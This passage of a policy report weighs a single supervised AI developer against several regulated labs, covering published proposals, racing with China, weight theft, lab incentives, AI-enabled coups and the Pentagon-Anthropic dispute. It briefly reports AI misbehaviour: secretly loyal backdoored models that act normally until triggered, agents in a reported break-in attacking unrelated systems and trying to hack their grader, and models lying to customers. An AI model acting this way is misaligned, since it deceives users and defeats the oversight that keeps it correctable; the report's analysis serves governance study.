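These controls would require much of the inspection that a monopoly is supposed to avoid. To enforce a computing threshold, the regulator has to know who owns large numbers of chips and what they run on them. It also has to check that nobody has split one large training run into several small ones, or built on a model that someone else trained. A regulator of five licensed labs would need the same records. If the government chose one of today's labs as the monopolist, companies such as Google and Meta would still own huge data centers for their other businesses, and inspectors would have to keep visiting those sites.

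Excluded companies would be simpler to inspect than a licensed lab in one respect, because the regulator would only have to find out whether they had trained a forbidden model. At a licensed lab, it would also have to judge whether the precautions are good enough, which takes more expertise. Under a monopoly, it would have to do that harder work at only one developer.

But excluded companies would have less reason to cooperate. A licensed lab shows inspectors its work to keep its license, while a company that trains a model in secret has no license to lose. Its engineers also can't report a safety problem to the regulator without exposing the project.

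The monopolist would probably help find companies that break the monopoly, since they threaten its sales. Bell also objected quickly to outside equipment on its network, but it warned against harmless devices as well as harmful ones. An AI regulator would need its own inspectors to check the monopolist's accusations, and those inspectors could instead supervise several licensed labs.

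## Proposals for a single supervised AI project

Most published designs for a single AI project rely on chip sales, treaties, subsidies or public ownership. Few supporters propose licensing one company and banning the rest. The supervisor's power over the developer varies greatly from one design to another.

### The main designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies, and the leading AI and chip companies. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter jet program, in which allies help pay for an American-led project and get varying degrees of access to the technology. The US government would consult its partners but make the decisions itself, and partners who disagreed could leave. The partnership would train one pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.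 If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Private labs could join the partnership, adapt its models, or train smaller ones of their own.

Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely American government project. It ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and they rest on the assumption that frontier training will soon cost too much for almost anyone else. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better methods let more developers afford it. The success of fast followers such as DeepSeek suggests that this is already happening.

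Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for such a project, modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat. The founders would be the United States and eight allies. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the organization's approval, and would jointly hire one or more companies to build AGI. Non-members that obeyed the limit could buy access to the models and would get a share of the profits, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. The limit is loose by current standards, since Moonshot used less than 1% of that computation to train Kimi K2.5, but the organization could lower it.

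The voting rules would make the treaty hard to enforce against its most powerful member. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including those to enforce the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other members would have at most 48%, so they could never vote to penalize the United States. Their real protection would be technical, since leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

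Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep the developer private. In the single-company version, investors anywhere could buy shares in one American corporation. Even rival governments could each buy up to perhaps 20%. The US government would subsidize the company, let it buy its competitors despite antitrust law, and make it harder for other developers to get chips. The government could still block an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company would be better than several, and intends the arrangement only for the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

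Some of what makes this company attractive to investors would make it harder to regulate. The government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, never to nationalize the company or tax away its profits. In doing so, it would give up the threat of a takeover, which California kept as the last step in its enforcement process for PG&E. Bostrom also hopes that owning shares will give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. The same people might resist a safety order that lowered the share price, which is a problem for the test of independence. Bostrom recognizes that ordinary regulation may be too slow, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously.

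In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders propose that if the two companies fail financially, the government should take them over and separate their research from their computing. Congress would oversee the research side, as it does the national laboratories. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. This condition had not been met in December 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Other private labs could continue, so the plan would create a single project only if those labs closed.

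The March 2026 white paper *After the AI Crash* starts from a similar event but proposes a different remedy. Congress would turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud-computing service and apply utility-style regulation to AI markets, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

Sitaraman's proposal also draws on utility law but doesn't depend on a crash or a monopoly. The AI industry has several layers, from chips and data centers to models and the products that companies build on them, and Sitaraman asks which layers need utility rules and which rules suit each one. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) list the options: a government could stop a company in one layer from owning businesses in another, require companies to treat customers equally, regulate prices, make companies' systems work together, or offer a public alternative.

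Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes one such rule, a proposed law that would forbid labs to discriminate unreasonably between similar business customers in access, speed, price or quality. The report's example is Windsurf, a coding company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after news that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. The law would protect customers but would not stop a lab from training a dangerous model. A lab that refused a customer on safety grounds might also have to prove that its refusal was reasonable.

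| Proposal | Owner | Supervisor | Treatment of rivals | Access for users | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Governments and companies together | US government, after consulting allies | They get the newest chips late or not at all | Online, from the partnership or licensed organizations | Partners leave or stop paying for the next stage |
| International project (Forethought) | Member countries and outside investors | Board of member governments | They need approval to train above 10²⁷ operations | Online, for members and countries that obey the limit | A permanent arrangement replaces it within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner |
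| Single company (Bostrom) | Shareholders around the world | US government | The company buys them, or they struggle to get chips | The company decides, within the law | No fixed date; superintelligence may require a new system |
| Nationalization after a market failure (Schneier and Sanders) | US government for research; local or regional bodies for computing | Congress and fee regulators | They may continue | For regulated fees | No stated procedure; Congress could change the law |
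| Utility rules by layer (Sitaraman) | Mostly the present owners | Regulators | They may continue | Often on equal terms for similar customers | Lawmakers repeal the rules |

### Racing at home and with China

A single Western project could end the race between American labs but worsen the race with China. In a research note on centralization that Forethought published in 2024 and revised in 2025, Davidson and Hadshar expect less racing within the US, though perhaps not much less if the alternative is several well-regulated labs. They could not tell whether racing with China would increase or decrease.

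The argument for a single project starts from the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead has time to stop and test a dangerous system, while a country that is barely ahead may feel that it doesn't. A single project that pooled all the American labs' chips might extend the lead. Going faster now could then allow the project to go more slowly later, when the systems are more dangerous. Forethought's proposal for an international project depends on this idea. The project would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Under the proposal, AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop.

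The plan works only if China doesn't do the same. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, roughly the average since 2023, and pooling chips lets it work 25% faster. If China keeps its old pace, the lead grows to ten months after a year. If China also speeds up by 25%, it needs only 5.6 months to reach the Americans' current level, so the United States has less time to stop and test than it had before it centralized.

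Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single American project would intensify the race with China. China answered the American chip restrictions of 2022 with large state investments, and it might well respond to the project too. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it might centralize its own development or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy might also make the American project slower than expected. Even with a long lead, the project would find it hard to pause if the government had set it up to beat China, because any pause would look like giving up the lead.

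Some of the designs try to make China less worried. Bostrom would let Chinese investors share the profits and have some say in how the company is run, but admits that this wouldn't persuade China to abandon its own projects at present. Forethought would invite China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to accept. Belfield thinks an alliance would find it harder than one country to prepare an attack in secret, and could show China edited results of its safety tests. But the alliance would also keep the best chips away from China, which might worry Chinese leaders more than the test results reassured them.

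Commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's essay asked why there shouldn't be one global project. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that the argument for merging the American and Chinese projects is probably better than the argument for merging the American ones, since the US government can regulate a race between its own companies but not a race with China. But they thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to a merger.

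### Protecting models from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the whole training run. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar think China would try harder and sooner to steal from a project that the US government had declared a national priority, which would leave less time to build strong defenses. If the government also expanded the project, thieves would have more people to bribe or trick. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

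A commenter argued the opposite with a numerical example. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three labs, they must divide their efforts and have only a 33% chance at each, but they still have a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of succeeding at least once. For the three labs together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to cut its own risk to about 21%.

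The 70% figure assumes that the three attempts succeed or fail independently. If the government made every lab use the same security system, an attack that failed at one lab would probably fail at the others too, and the overall risk could be as low as 33%. The labs would then share any weakness in that system, but so would all the parts of a single project. The calculation also keeps the risk to the single project at 50%, although a more determined attacker might raise it.

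Another commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar should have compared the risk of theft for models of equal ability. A single project might attract thieves earlier because it would build powerful models earlier, but a model of a given ability would be equally worth stealing whoever built it, and the single project would guard it better. The reply was that seeing the US government put all its resources into one AGI project would also give Chinese leaders more reason to believe that AGI mattered and that the United States meant to dominate. The commenter noted that this might not apply to a project whose purpose was safety, but Davidson and Hadshar thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

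They conclude that centralizing would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Weaker thieves would face better defenses and have no special reason to try harder, while China would have the skill to keep trying and a stronger motive.

The government could also improve security without merging the labs. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, whose levels 4 and 5 are meant to resist determined governments. In 2024 no AI company had reached level 3. The highest levels may require windowless offices, a ban on personal devices, and background checks that cover employees' finances and relationships. A lab that adopted these rules alone would lose staff and work more slowly than its rivals, so Belfield expects labs to accept them only if the government requires all of them to comply and helps them do it. Davidson and Hadshar expected that the government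 could bring two to five projects to level 4 and perhaps level 5. If they are right, security is a reason to limit the number of labs but not to merge them into one.

### Does each extra project add a danger or a chance?

One commenter argued that Davidson and Hadshar had missed an important reason to centralize. Any project that builds AGI might produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The commenter believed that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if several safe ones already existed. Each extra project would therefore add risk, even if nobody were racing. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of getting at least one would be 5% with one project and about 23% with five.

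Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safer. A responsible lab could find a way to make AI safe and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that careful development can be profitable, which would leave other labs no excuse for carelessness. The commenter doubted that labs would give valuable secrets to competitors. If a lab did share a solution, the commenter estimated a 75% chance that it would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for evidence of danger and 20% for a good example.

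Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe. If a single success can protect everyone, having five projects instead of one raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 92%. But if a single failure can ruin everyone, having five projects lowers that chance to 1%, because all five must succeed.

Davidson thought that one success would matter more for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. Some months later, after customers had kept using models that lied to them, both sides had less faith that the market would reward safety. Davidson had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two probably better than six. In Polborn's race model, by contrast, two competitors are the worst case.

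The number of projects may also be a misleading guide to the number of gambles. A single project that trained ten different systems would take ten gambles, while a licensing authority could reduce the number without creating a monopoly by restricting five labs to a few closely inspected training runs. The commenter considered such strict regulation a form of centralization, but Davidson did not, because no single developer would control the technology.

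Other commenters expected a single project to be easier to stop after a warning sign, because fewer people would have to agree. One of them accepted that a government might stop several labs just as easily if it already supervised them all closely.

### How would a monopoly lab be paid?

None of these proposals gives a formula for the developer's income, although the formula could affect how fast the developer works. The calculations below are an inference from the history of utility regulation.

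Suppose a regulator treated a monopoly lab like the Bell System and let it recover its costs plus a return on its invested capital. Most of that capital would be computing equipment. The lab buys $20 billion of chips a year, and each chip lasts five years. At the start of a typical year, its chips are worth 20 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = $60 billion after depreciation. If it has operating costs of $15 billion, depreciation of $20 billion and an allowed return of 10%, it may collect

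15 + 20 + (0.10 × 60) = $41 billion.

If investors could earn 8% elsewhere, the extra two percentage points would be worth $1.2 billion a year to them. Buying another $10 billion of chips would add $200 million to this gain in the first year, while spending the same amount on safety staff would add nothing.

This is the Averch–Johnson effect again, but it is more dangerous in a lab. A telephone company that invested too much ended up with unnecessary equipment, whereas a lab could use the extra chips to train more capable models, which might speed up the development its regulator wanted to slow down.

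Because chips wear out quickly, the formula would also penalize a pause in buying them. If the lab bought none for a year, its rate base would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion, and the investors' extra gain would also fall by a third. For a utility whose equipment lasted 40 years, skipping a year's purchases would reduce both by only about 5%.

An excess return might have a modest effect on the speed of development. If a lab responded as strongly as the energy utilities that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied, it would have 6% to 8% more computing equipment for an excess return of two percentage points. Forethought's plan to make training runs three to ten times larger would have a much larger effect.

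A regulator could also decide in advance how much equipment to include in the rate base. This would give it strong influence over the pace of development, but it would need to know how the lab used its chips. The regulator might approve $10 billion of equipment for serving customers and later find that the lab had used it for training.

A price cap would not reward the lab for buying chips, but the regulator would have to predict how quickly costs would fall. If all the lab's costs fell at the rate Goldstein and Salib estimate for training costs, the drop would be about 65% a year. A regulator that expected a 40% fall would leave the lab with very large profits, and one that expected 80% could bankrupt it. As under any price cap, the lab could also increase its profit by cutting safety staff.

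Belfield's partnership and Forethought's international project would work through contractors, whose incentives would depend on how they were paid. A fee of 5% of costs would have the same flaw as the rate base, because the contractor would earn another $500 million by spending an extra $10 billion. With a fixed fee of $2 billion a year, the contractor would earn the same whether it bought more chips or stopped for six months to test a model. A fixed fee would suit a cautious regulator better, though the contractor would have little reason to keep costs down, and Belfield notes that the F-35 program is notorious for its overruns. The regulator could also hold back part of the fee until outside experts had finished their tests, but the contractor might then neglect dangers that the tests didn't cover.

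Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil-service salaries and limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. The project would have no shareholders, so nobody would profit directly from buying more chips. The Atomic Energy Commission had no shareholders either, but it still hurried to approve reactors because Congress wanted them.

Bostrom's company would set its own prices. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that a lone lab could charge far more than its costs and pay its researchers less, since they would have nowhere else to go. It could then spend the extra money on reaching AGI sooner. Davidson and Hadshar worried that such a lab could make this money by selling only its weaker models while keeping the best for itself. A regulator that wanted to slow AI down should probably avoid this option, because the lab would be free to spend its profits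 on going faster.

### Central control and innovation

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Thierer argues that societies find out which ideas work through competition. If officials controlled AI, Thierer contends, they would have to choose which companies to support and which technical methods to develop, and the industry would stagnate. Thierer would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

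Weaker proposals already under discussion would give the US government part ownership of AI companies without creating a single project. According to R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), OpenAI has proposed to give the government a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants it to own 50% of the top American AI companies. Both plans would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a safety order that reduced its value by 10% would reduce the value of a 5% government stake by $5 billion.

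Commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued over nuclear fusion, a case that fits Thierer's theory. One said that researchers were exploring many approaches in the 1960s, until supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and computers anyway. A third estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. That suggests the alternatives deserved more attention, but not that any would have produced electricity sooner.

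Schneier and Sanders point to the American record of public research in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. Sitaraman adds that utility rules don't have to hold back innovation, because businesses invest more when they can rely on a service at a fair price. Lawmakers wrote some of those rules to make an industry grow faster. Sitaraman's argument answers Thierer well, but it should worry anyone who wants utility regulation to slow AI down.

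Davidson and Hadshar describe a compromise that would preserve some competition. A single project would do only pre-training, which is the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests and any further training those tests required. More than five private companies would then adapt and sell its models. Customers would still have a choice of products, and the project could not charge them monopoly prices. But only one organization would decide how to train the underlying models, so if it chose a dangerous method, every company's products could inherit the flaw.

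## Power held by a single developer, and power over it

A project that controlled all frontier AI would have power far beyond its own industry. Its managers might abuse that power, or the government might abuse its own power through the project. Both dangers matter mainly for the tests of independence and sanction. A regulator may depend on the developer too much to punish it, and if the government controls the developer's license, the developer may be unable to refuse its demands.

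### How one project gathers power

Forethought's research note on centralization describes several ways that merging the labs would concentrate power. The merged project would get the chips, staff and customers that its rivals would otherwise have had. It would also lose its best-informed critics. Engineers at one lab can often tell when a rival's claims are implausible, and their employer gains if they say so. After a merger, most people with that knowledge would work for the project.

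A lone developer would also have less reason to sell its best models. A lab that holds back its best model loses customers to its rivals, but a lone developer could keep the model for its own use. Everyone else would fall behind, including the journalists, courts and opposition parties that might need similar tools to hold the developer to account.

The project would probably be closer to the government than any of today's labs. Forethought points out that officials have limited time and that there is only one president. If officials dealt with one project instead of five, they would probably give it more government resources and rely on it more. The regulator would then be supervising a project that the regulator's superiors worked with every week.

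### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme abuse, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. The paper lists three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and to behave normally until they needed it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpassed top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers.

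On this account, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup, and one could happen even in an established democracy. Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

A single project would make exclusive access easier to keep, because no rival would be selling anything similar. Forethought thinks it would also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer independent experts could find it. But having several labs doesn't remove the danger, because a few executives at one of five labs could keep its best model from their own colleagues. Davidson and colleagues count concentration of power inside a leading project as a risk alongside concentration between projects.

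Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A country with a single project would have to buy from abroad to have several providers.

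### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began in late 2025 shows what happens when a government and a lab disagree while other labs are available. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block uses the terms prohibited, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

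In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

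On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk in March, under two laws.

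The government had a serious argument. Elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and a supplier that refuses some lawful uses may later refuse others. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a secret operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But a commander can't easily plan an operation that relies on a tool if the tool's maker might object partway through.

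### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the older law. She found that a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The government had by then backed away from its claim that the company could do so, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court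 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The older law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the newer one, from 2018, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions were no defense, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's views on AI safety were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They rejected the argument that Anthropic had no remote off switch, saying that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

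Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they conflict on the government's motive. Lin had direct evidence of retaliation, because in his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing points the other way, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only when the company refused the contract term.

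On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

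### If Anthropic had been the only developer

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that there were many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Suppose the military valued Claude with the two restrictions at 90, a rival model without them at 95, and having no frontier AI at 0. If the rival were available, the military would choose it over Claude and be slightly better off. If Anthropic were the only developer, the military would lose 90 by turning it down, so the government would have to accept the restrictions or force the company to drop them.

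A monopolist would also have more to lose. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it would have kept most of its private customers. A monopolist with an exclusive government license could lose its whole business.

The result would depend on whether the government could legally compel the company. If it couldn't, the managers of one private firm would decide for the whole country whether the armed forces could use frontier AI in autonomous weapons. People who share Anthropic's concerns might welcome that decision, but voters could not remove the managers if they disliked the next one. If the government could compel the company, the restrictions would disappear, and employees who objected would have no other lab to join. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests his department would have tried compulsion.

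A state-owned project would be less able to resist the government than a private monopolist. As a private company, Anthropic could sue the government and had a constitutional right to criticize it. As Lin explained in the ruling, the government has more freedom to restrict the speech of its own employees. A president could also probably replace the head of a public project who refused an order.

The dispute also complicates the claim that a single developer would make safety easier to enforce. The company wanted to keep the restrictions and the government wanted to remove them, so having only one developer could have made a safeguard easier to remove.

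### A developer the state can't do without

Dependence can also protect a developer. In April 2026, about two months after the president's order, Anthropic was working with several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Lin had suspended the order by then, but these agencies did not have to work with Anthropic. A lead in one useful ability was apparently enough to bring the government back to a supplier it had called a danger, and a monopolist would have such a lead in every ability.

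The government would also depend on the developer for information, as the FCC depended on Bell and California's utility commission on PG&E. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a security clearance, and it tests each new model before using it. Yet Michael's memo warned of "backdoors" without a technical explanation of how they could exist. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. A safety regulator would need to know much more than the Pentagon did, including how the developer trained the model, and under a monopoly it would have no engineers at a rival lab to ask.

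A monopolist would also have more reason to lobby against safety rules. Suppose a rule costs the industry $500 million a year. Each of five equal labs would save $100 million by defeating it, and would prefer that another lab pay for the campaign. A monopolist would save the whole $500 million, so it would be willing to spend much more. Labs can get around this problem by lobbying together. CCIA and three other technology associations filed a joint brief for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But competitors can also take opposite sides. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business, while some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. With only one developer, few people outside it would have the knowledge to write such a brief.

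People disagree about why AI companies ask for regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies may want rules that keep out newcomers, as Stigler's theory holds. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 12.5% of the revenue of a lab that took in $400 million. Companies may also sincerely fear the technology. In Gan's race model, labs would accept delays under a common rule that none would accept alone, so a lab with that fear would have good reason to ask for a law.

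A company would make the same speeches under either reading, so the details of its proposals are better evidence. The state laws described earlier mostly burden developers with revenue above $500 million, which does little to keep newcomers out. A company that asked for an exclusive license would deserve much more suspicion. The Pentagon dispute is some evidence that Anthropic's concerns are sincere, since the company risked billions of dollars for them, although its stand may also have won it customers and staff.

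A monopolist would also be the only lab that could later hire the regulator's staff, so an official who had been strict with it might have to leave the field. Barring officials from joining the developer for several years after they leave the regulator would help, but it would deter many of the experts the regulator needs.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Splitting oversight between several bodies can limit the power of a single project. In the Anthropic dispute, the courts were the most effective of these bodies. Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the Pentagon's later win in another court left most of her ruling's effects in place.

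Agencies under the president did much less to check him. Within a week of his order, departments including the Treasury, Commerce and Veterans Affairs had begun to cut off Claude. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to make independent safety judgments, refused a request to use Claude. That decision was about the commission's own software, so it doesn't show that politics affected its safety decisions. But a new AI regulator might find it just as hard to contradict a president. The older supply-chain law also required the Pentagon to decide in writing that no milder measure would work, and Lin found no record of which milder measures it had considered. Splitting oversight would help most if it included courts, legislatures or states that the president doesn't control.

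Published audits would partly make up for the lack of rivals. If each audit had a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty, three independent audits would together have a 66% chance. The gain would be smaller if the auditors used the same methods, or if all of them relied on the project for access and future contracts. Publication would at least let other experts see what the auditors had failed to test.

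Forethought also suggests limiting the project's political activity, for example by forbidding it to lobby, advertise or invest in media companies. Both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected speech, so a private monopolist would probably challenge such limits under the First Amendment. Strict limits could also prevent a developer from telling the public that the government was misusing its models. A cap on political spending would be less likely to do this than a ban on public statements.

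Outsiders' access rights are more useful if outsiders hold their own copies of a model. A developer can at any time cut off customers who use its model online, but Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies on the Pentagon's systems. Giving copies to a few universities or allied governments would provide similar protection, but each copy would be another target for thieves. The copies would also be outdated within months if the project kept its newer models to itself.

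### Repealing rules and restoring rivals

Forethought's main objection to all these safeguards is that they are policies a government can reverse, whereas a lab with competitors has to satisfy its customers to survive. If a government had a 5% chance each year of repealing or ignoring the safeguards, they would have about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. Forethought says it has seen no plan that looks robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

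Bringing back competition after such a failure could be slow. The AT&T case took more than nine years from lawsuit to breakup, even though AT&T was easy to divide. An AI project would be easier to split in one respect, because a government could copy its models and give them to several new companies, if those companies could get chips and staff. But a government that had just removed the limits on its own AI project would have little reason to give its models to competitors.

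Competition doesn't always protect the public either. The Pentagon needed only one capable lab to accept its terms. If five labs each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 3%, compared with 50% for a monopolist. Several labs could also concentrate power by cooperating closely with one another and the government, or one of them could use AI to speed up its research until the rest couldn't catch up.

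For that last case, Forethought suggests making the leading lab sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts better methods as extra chips. If spending on computation triples every year and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, effective computation grows about 8.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gap is roughly 13 months of progress. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the frontier in 2026, so the rule would have changed little then. It would matter if one lab began to get further ahead, though it would also spread powerful models more widely.

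## Several labs under shared rules: the events of 2026

A monopoly is justified only if it works better than several labs that obey the same rules. In 2026 most leaders of American labs said they wanted common limits, and some labs slowed down, but by December no federal law required them to.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked all frontier labs to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, so models had been improving much faster since the summer. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

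Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Labs would keep training models under this plan. Amodei thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

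The leaders of three rival labs, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he thought each lab already had enough reason to be careful, since it could face heavy liability for any harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

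Zuckerberg's refusal shows the weakness of a private agreement. If four labs slow down and a fifth doesn't, the fifth can take their customers, so the four have a reason to abandon the agreement. A law could bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, and under a monopoly only the one developer would have to agree.

Critics doubted the motives of those who did agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown might help it stay ahead. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture".

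Anthropic did slow down a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists the measures the company announced on November 30. When Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will now wait two weeks before using it in research on making later models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

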